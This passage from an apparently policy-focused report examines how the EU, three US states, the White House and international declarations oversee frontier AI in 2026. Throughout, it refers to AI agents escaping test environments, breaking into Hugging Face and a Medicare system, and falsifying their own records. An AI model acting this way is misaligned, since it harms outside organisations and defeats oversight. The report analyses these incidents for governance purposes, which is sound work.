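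Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, citing people familiar with the matter. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report and a more cautious statement from a Commission spokesperson, who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The AI Office was therefore still at the first step four months after its powers took effect.

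### Staff and outside help

One reason may be a shortage of staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. In an earlier reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the whole AI Office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that most of those 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two counts may cover different groups or dates. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. On either count, the unit has about a quarter of that number.

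The AI Office can also call on outsiders. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who serve renewable two-year terms and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. On 9 October it held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, how well people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems. The European Commission says the Office has also invited bids for technical help, including a contract to evaluate the safety of AI agents.

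It has three channels for complaints. One is for the public and covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Another is for businesses that build products on someone else's model and think its provider has broken the rules. The third is for whistleblowers and may be the most useful for frontier AI. An employee who sees models escaping a test environment, as OpenAI did in May, can now report it confidentially, without waiting for the company to decide whether it counts as a serious incident.

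The AI Office still depends heavily on what developers choose to document. In an open letter to EU leaders, supported by the AI researcher Stuart Russell among others, Pour Demain and two other organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The power to verify should probably come first, because an AI Office that cannot check a developer's answers will find it hard to justify removing a model from the market.

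### Foreign, unreleased and internal models

The Act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters or trained the model, so it covers OpenAI and Anthropic. It is much harder to apply to a developer that keeps its model off the European market, even if people elsewhere use that model to attack European targets.

Unreleased models are the main legal difficulty. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Another provision exempts pre-release research and testing more generally, but not "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks out of a sealed test and attacks a real company has acted in the real world, but its developer did not intend to test it there. Euronews'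 *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of whether the Act covers such cases.

The Commission can argue that a developer planning to sell a model in Europe should already be assessing the model's risks during training and testing, because its 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main pretraining run. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that reading in October.

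An exemption for models that have not yet reached the market may cover some models and not others. According to Stan, the two models that attacked Hugging Face included Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, the exemption should not cover it. The case for exempting the other model would be much stronger if it was purely internal.

It is even less certain whether the Act covers internal deployment. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, says that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service, and if people's rights are not affected. A model that only sorts the company's post would clearly be exempt. But many developers now use unreleased models to write the code for their next products, and no court has decided whether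 that use is essential. The Commission could argue that it is, and a company could reply that its engineers would have written the code without the model.

For now, the AI Office's powers under European law are least certain over the models that caused the most trouble in 2026. If an internal-only model caused a breach in Europe like the Medicare one, the Act's reporting duty might not apply. The Commission could ask for information about such a model if it needed that information to assess a model already on sale, but a demand to evaluate the unreleased model itself would be easier to challenge.

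### The burden on innovation

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He warned that it would slow the development of frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that build on it. Google signed but also worried that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. That month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years.

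In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

Virkkunen's reply, that good rules build the trust innovation needs, is hard to test. A better defence is that Article 55 applies only to the most advanced models, and many of their developers had already promised to test them and publish safety frameworks. Building an app on one of these models does not give a start-up the developer's duties. The start-up may even benefit from those duties, because it relies on a model it cannot inspect.

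Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is stronger than his complaint about cost. More than a year after the duties took effect, a developer still cannot be sure whether the Act covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by publishing its interpretation, without weakening the duties. The duties may be costly, but the incidents of 2026 also imposed costs on other companies, including Hugging Face, itself an AI company.

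## What do United States laws and pledges require?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all headquartered in the United States, and most of the people, records and unreleased models an overseer would want to see are probably there too. The EU's strongest threat is to keep a model off its market, which has little effect on a model used only inside the company. With the right law, American authorities can order a company to account for even an unreleased model. Any multilateral system will therefore depend heavily on what American law requires and on whether American officials may share what they learn.

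Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI, but three states have. The White House has obtained promises from six companies, and a federal centre tests models, but only with the developers' consent.

### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it is a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

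The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its heaviest duties start a year later, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. So only California's law is in force as of December 2026.

New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. All three laws use the same compute threshold and place most of their duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

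| Duty of a large developer | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
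| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No section on this | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |

The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased models. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

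The company still writes this policy and can change it, but it must follow the version in force. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

That gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. If a company promises outside tests "where appropriate", it would be hard to show that it had broken its promise. Only New York requires a description "in detail". But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks in New York and California identical, so those two words may not change much.

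A large developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent it involved outside evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The European Code of Practice is stricter on this point because it normally requires signatories to use outside evaluators.

The American laws are clearer than Europe's about internal models. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases one, and its framework must cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. But the states receive only a summary of the company's own assessments, by default every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires its new AI office to agree to the change.

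### What counts as an incident

The deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, which all three laws define narrowly and in the same way. The definition covers four kinds of incident. Two are the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, but both count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

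The Medicare breach probably did not count as a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and nothing published about it suggests catastrophic harm. If it had, and the deadlines ran from 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the breach, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. Both dates were well before the company told Australia.

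The Hugging Face break-in comes closer, because the agents involved had learned to falsify some of their records. OpenAI and California could have a long legal dispute over whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Late changes to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This spares companies from reporting every odd laboratory result, but officials may not hear about an escape that did little damage, which they could learn from at the least harm to the public. Expanding the definition to include unauthorised access to outside systems would make more difference than shortening California's deadline to 72 hours.

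Foreign governments also have to rely on the states to forward reports. Companies report to California's Office of Emergency Services, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, or to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. Illinois lets officials forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which might be broad enough to include Australia's government, but this hasn't been tested.

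New York and Illinois will publish yearly reports with anonymised information about incidents, starting in 2028 and 2029. The reports may help researchers, but they will arrive far too late to help a government whose systems an AI agent has just entered.

### Who can speak up

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In Illinois, the company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation.

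In Illinois, the whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but a data-centre engineer who notices an agent outside its test environment might not, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California's legislators removed contractors from their version, according to the State Assembly's analysis. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there would have to rely on other laws.

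### Illinois's yearly audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require an outside audit of whether a large developer has kept to its framework, published accurate reports and told the state about risks from internal use. California and New York do not require such an audit. The audit will not cover the separate duty to report incidents.

The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. To protect its secrets, the company can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, so a large accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few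 specialists.

In the final report, the auditor must describe any material breaches, assess the company's internal controls, explain the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials also get a redacted copy. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, suggested that regulators should sometimes see the whole report.

The audit mainly tests whether the company follows its own rules. Suppose a framework promises to monitor all "high-risk" agents and defines the term so that it covers only three. If the company monitors those three, an auditor could find that it has complied in full, even if hundreds of other agents run without monitoring. The auditor might criticise the definition when assessing internal controls, but the law does not set a level of safety the company must reach.

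The statute also leaves "financial interest" undefined. It is not clear whether Accenture, which Anthropic is paying for embedded evaluation, could also audit the company under Illinois law. Other developers will face similar questions as they look for auditors in a small market. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which seems sensible, if only because it would expose such problems early.

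### How far three states can reach

The law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that these states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, wherever it is based, and therefore to practically every major developer in the world. It says only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

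The three states have roughly 20% of the country's population, but lawmakers estimate that they make up about 40% of its AI market, Capitol News Illinois reported. A company could withdraw its models from all three, but it is much cheaper to write one framework that satisfies the strictest state and use it everywhere. Illinois's audit requirement may therefore apply nationwide in practice without a vote in Congress. The Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws, and Congress has already tried to override them.

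New York and Illinois have planned for a federal law. New York's office may accept a company's compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reports, provided the company sends the state a copy. Illinois will accept federal rules as a substitute only if they also require independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. These provisions are a small domestic version of mutual recognition, but they cover only federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not satisfy either state, even if it contained the same facts.

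### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that a detailed law may lock in the wrong rules, but that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they know most about the technology, but it requires them to disclose what they are doing and tries to check whether their disclosures are true.

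The argument is a good one for a first law. If California had fixed a list of tests in 2025, many would have been too easy for 2026 models. A duty to publish and follow a framework does not go out of date in the same way.

So far, though, California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. The state receives summaries and incident reports, can act against materially false statements, and may hear from whistleblowers. But SB 53 doesn't require a yearly audit or give the state a right to test models itself, so a false claim could easily go unnoticed unless an employee reported it.

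Ziosi and colleagues accept that further measures should follow SB 53. California still needs to strengthen the pool of evaluators who can check companies' claims, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and which incident reports to examine first. These administrative decisions have lasting effects, because a state that accepts a two-page framework in the first year will find it hard to demand fifty pages in the third.

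The writers have inside knowledge of the field, but also possible conflicts of interest. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a two-page agreement, called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

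The companies made four commitments:

- to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems
- to have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- to have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and receive the auditors' reports

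Accountants would recognise the design, since banks and other large companies organise their controls in much the same layers.

The accord had no dates at first. The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force told developers to report misbehaviour by their models and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

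On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee should meet by the same day to review compliance, although the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim" for this.

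Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. The published terms also don't specify what the auditor may see, when the work must end or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. An auditor who sees only the released models, reports to the board in 2029 and publishes nothing would arguably satisfy them. Illinois's law covers most of these points, and a developer that wanted to make its promise meaningful could adopt the Illinois terms a year early.

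Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an "independent" assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped to design a company's controls and then assesses them within a narrow scope. The firm's report might be favourable and accurate, but customers might still read far too much into it.

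Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria, accept outside review of their work and be accredited where appropriate. The article acknowledges that Schellman, the firm Desai runs, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules. That is a reason for caution about accreditation as the remedy, but it does not weaken the criticism, which anyone can check against the four commitments.

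### The case for voluntary promises

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president praised this preference on the day of the signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) also reports Trump's practical argument that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to examine them. The Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can pursue anyone who misuses a model.

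The administration's best argument is probably speed, since companies can revise a pledge quickly. The accord gave companies about three months to hire an auditor, while Illinois gave them almost eighteen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technical progress had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the accord as a start, and according to its text, some of the measures might eventually become law.

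The point about complexity is weaker. METR found flaws in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring, which shows that outsiders can do useful work if a company gives them access. Relying on law enforcement also makes more sense when criminals misuse a model than when a model breaks into a health service while its developer is testing it.

The recent record of self-policing is not encouraging either. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

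The pledges and the state laws may support each other. The accord itself creates no legal duties, but if a company writes its promise of an outside auditor into its published framework, California can require it to keep that promise. A company that claimed to have had an independent audit that it never arranged might also breach the ban on materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

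### Federal testing without compulsion

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the federal government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That access let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside its British counterpart.

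The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which is mainly a list of tasks for government agencies, directs CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers. But CAISI cannot require developers to provide a model, and it cannot stop a release if it finds something alarming.

An executive order in June 2026 followed the same principle. It created a 30-day window in which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A month is long enough to run a good set of hacking tests, but METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest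 that it is short for anything that requires interviews and internal records.

In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before they release their most advanced models. The Department of Energy, which has experience with nuclear secrets, would run the programme. CAISI is the obvious alternative, because it already has staff who test models and already works with the companies. Either choice needs a majority in a deadlocked Congress and the signature of a president who opposes new AI safety rules.

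A law that only made CAISI's current tests mandatory would not cover internal models, such as the one behind the Medicare breach. It also would not let CAISI delay a release, even if the results were alarming.

For other countries, the most useful addition might be permission to share results, because a right for CAISI to test unreleased models would leave them no better informed if it had to keep the findings within the United States. If Congress granted both, CAISI could show the findings to its partners in the International Network, and Australia or Japan could learn about a dangerous model before it reached their systems.

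## What have governments agreed with one another?

Since 2023, governments have endorsed several international texts on frontier AI. None is a treaty, so a government or company that ignores one breaks no law. Critics can still hold the signatories to their words, so the choice of verb matters. If a company commits to publishing its test results, anyone can check a year later whether it did, but a company that only recognises the importance of publishing them has made no promise to check.

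### Seoul and Hiroshima

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set out when a severe risk would become intolerable, and to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

No later international text contains a stronger promise, but each company sets its own level. On outside scrutiny, the companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that involved nobody could keep the promise by saying so. Twenty companies had signed by early 2025, and METR counted twelve published frameworks that year, which suggests that some signatories did not keep their promise to publish one, even though it was the easiest to check.

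The European Union and ten countries, including the United States, signed a separate text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety. The International Network, which has since run the joint tests, grew out of this statement.

The G7 countries concentrated on reporting. In October 2023 they endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies under their Hiroshima Process. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before and after release, publicly reporting what the models can and cannot do, and sharing information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began collecting reports on how companies apply the code. Each company fills in a seven-part questionnaire on subjects from how it identifies risks to how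 it labels AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because they all answer the same questions, their reports are easier to compare than their safety frameworks. But each decides how much detail to give, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. A company could write that outside experts attack every major model before release, but not name the experts or give any results.

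Many countries outside the G7 support the Hiroshima AI Process through a Friends Group. The list of members in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) includes India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, but not China. Norway is also a member. In the Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, its representative warns that "principles without implementation are decoration" and calls for a move from principles to practice.

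### The Call for Control

Norway then helped to start a new initiative. In mid-September 2026 its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies with arms manufacturers. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of defence companies had said they were losing control of what they made, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Less than a week later, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

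Leaders who endorse the Call make requests but promise nothing specific themselves. The first request is for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified outsiders to assess the risks. It is unclear who would make the tests mandatory. A legislature could require them of every company, but a company that required them only in its own protocol could later drop them. "Deployment" is also ambiguous. If it means public release, the tests would not cover models used only internally, such as the one behind the Medicare breach.

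The second request is that governments and regional organisations coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The leaders could start on this without waiting for anyone else. Australia, Canada and the European Commission, for instance, could agree to forward incident reports to one another, but the Call sets no date for doing so. Access matters most to signatories such as Kenya, which had only a limited role in the Network's joint tests.

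Finally, in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders ask UN members to "explore" creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Governments had no agreed trigger for an emergency meeting in the summer of 2026, and this would give them one. But someone would have to define the thresholds, which the International Network has not done, and measure whether a model had crossed them.

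Counts of the Call's supporters differ. The official launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are fewer countries than leaders because two of the 22 names on the published list are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The list remains open, so one more country may have joined by then.

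Supporters at the launch included Germany, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not France, the UK, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States or China. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that a country may stay off the list without opposing the idea. France's actions support that reading. It convened a Security Council meeting on the same subject two days after the launch, and sponsored its own declaration in November.

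### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

A meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Companies signed it alongside governments, so it includes promises from those who would have to carry them out, though only some of the text is firm. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text.

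| Subject | What signatories commit to | What they only recognise or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation | Set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Which standards and tools the framework will use |
| Publication | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | What the repository will contain |
| Outside evaluators | Developers will support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides what is appropriate |
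| Shutdown | Developers will build mechanisms to stop models within their control | When to use them |
| Incidents | Share information and develop early warning, in general terms | Common categories of incident, and whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | How the channels will work |
| Liability | Nothing | The need for laws to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage |
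| Open-weight models | Nothing | The risk that people remove a model's safeguards |

The promise to publish findings in a standard format could be the most useful of these. A format that recorded the instructions, settings and scoring method would have helped the three institutes that tested Llama in 2024 see much sooner why their maths scores differed. But whoever publishes a finding decides whether it is sensitive. A company could withhold the worst result of the year by claiming, perhaps correctly, that it would help attackers.

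One passage commits all signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, and calls for independent evaluation without qualification. In another, developers make a much weaker promise to support outside evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outside evaluators access for six days a year could say that this is its existing practice.

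The stronger passage also depends on national authorities having standards. A company in Europe must obey the AI Act whether or not it signs a declaration. The American federal government has set no binding safety standards for OpenAI and Anthropic to comply with. The passage could make a difference if a government recognised a voluntary standard, because signatories would then have promised to meet a standard that the law does not require.

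In the Paris Call, developers promise more on shutdown than on evaluation. Their shutdown mechanisms must work during training and internal use as well as after release. This would be progress for any company that cannot quickly stop its own agents. But it would probably have made little difference to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had noticed the earlier escapes and chose to let the test continue. The Paris Call does not specify what should trigger a shutdown. It also covers only models within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded.

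Macron announced that everyone had made commitments to share alerts better after serious incidents. The signatories did make that general promise, but on the practical steps they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on categories of incident, sharing timely information and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, without committing to create one.

Canada and OpenAI have both signed the declaration, but it sets no deadline for reports and does not define a serious incident. If an OpenAI agent entered a Canadian health portal and OpenAI took 83 days to write to the Canadian government, as it did with Australia, it would be hard to show which part of the declaration OpenAI had broken.

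Signatories of the Paris Call want to share information about a broad range of events, including AI control incidents and early signs of serious harm. The escapes that OpenAI saw in May would have counted as such early signs.

### Who signed in Paris

The official lists do not match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch page, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries, but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

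The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. The difference has little practical effect, since even the Dutch text does not mention verification in its commitments.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face are on both lists of companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

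On these lists, 24 countries have endorsed the Call for Control, the Paris Call or both. Only five have endorsed both: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Every member of the International Network except South Korea and the United States has endorsed at least one, if the Commission president's endorsement counts for the EU. The countries that already test models together therefore mostly agree on the general direction but have not yet agreed on a single text.

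### The case for a declaration without penalties

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA criticized the Paris Call for lacking teeth. That description is hard to dispute, because the signatories set no common limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties, and appointed nobody to check whether they keep their promises.

Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, had already argued after the UN meetings in September that countries should move straight to binding measures. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. The institute wants every country to license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. It also wants companies held liable for harm, executives held criminally liable when the harm is significant, and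 the most dangerous research halted, particularly research on AI that improves itself. Countries would bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

Any one country could adopt these measures without a treaty, and a large market such as the EU could put significant pressure on developers. But today's science cannot guarantee safety. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment even after reading Anthropic's internal report, so a regulator that took the requirement to guarantee safety literally would license nobody. The institute might welcome that result, but it makes a coalition of governments harder to form.

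The best argument for starting with a declaration is that the voluntary promise companies made in Seoul in 2024, to publish safety frameworks, later became law. California has required it since January 2026 at the latest, and New York and Illinois have adopted the same requirement. Legislators found it easier to require something that most of the leading companies had already agreed to do. The promise probably did not cause the laws by itself, but it made it much harder for companies to claim that the requirement was impossible to meet.

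Speed is another advantage. Macron got rival companies and several governments to agree on one text within seven weeks of the Security Council meeting, whereas a treaty would have taken years. A declaration is also easy to join, which may help explain why Britain, cautious about such texts in the past, is on the Dutch list.

It took almost twenty months to get from Seoul to the first state law, and that law still doesn't require a yearly audit. Companies can also cite a declaration as a reason not to legislate. The Paris Call would be easier to defend if its signatories had set a date for the first shared findings. They didn't, so outsiders will have to judge it by whether the public repository appears and what the companies put in it.

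### The United Nations

Nearly every country belongs to the UN, including the United States and China, but the UN has little power over AI companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review the evidence and report on it every year without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss rules, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect developers or give them orders.

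The panel can still influence governments, much as climate scientists do. According to Aguirre, it warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face break-in. Because the panel's members come from many regions, its warnings may influence the Kenyan or Brazilian government more than those from an American company or a British institute. But to measure the problem, its experts mostly have to rely on what companies and national institutes publish.

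France brought the subject to the Security Council on 23 September, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree that AI must not be allowed to build biological weapons. He also asked them to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted safeguards against AI becoming too powerful to control, and both warned against letting one company or country hold all that power.

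Companies rarely ask the Security Council to regulate them. The request may be sincere, but they also have commercial reasons to prefer one set of global rules to dozens of national ones. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied that the companies were admitting "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he said Britain would put the control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards.

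Britain's position has changed markedly since February 2025, when it refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, citing concerns about national security and "global governance" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). On 12 November 2026, three days after the Paris Call, it agreed to work more closely with Norway on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

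The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which no other body in this field can do. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could impose rules on frontier AI only if both accepted them.

In a farewell address to world leaders on 22 September, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. On 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue the deadline. It falls late in Britain's G20 year, so the UN and G20 efforts could reinforce each other, but they could also leave diplomats negotiating two sets of standards at once.

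### American and Chinese objections

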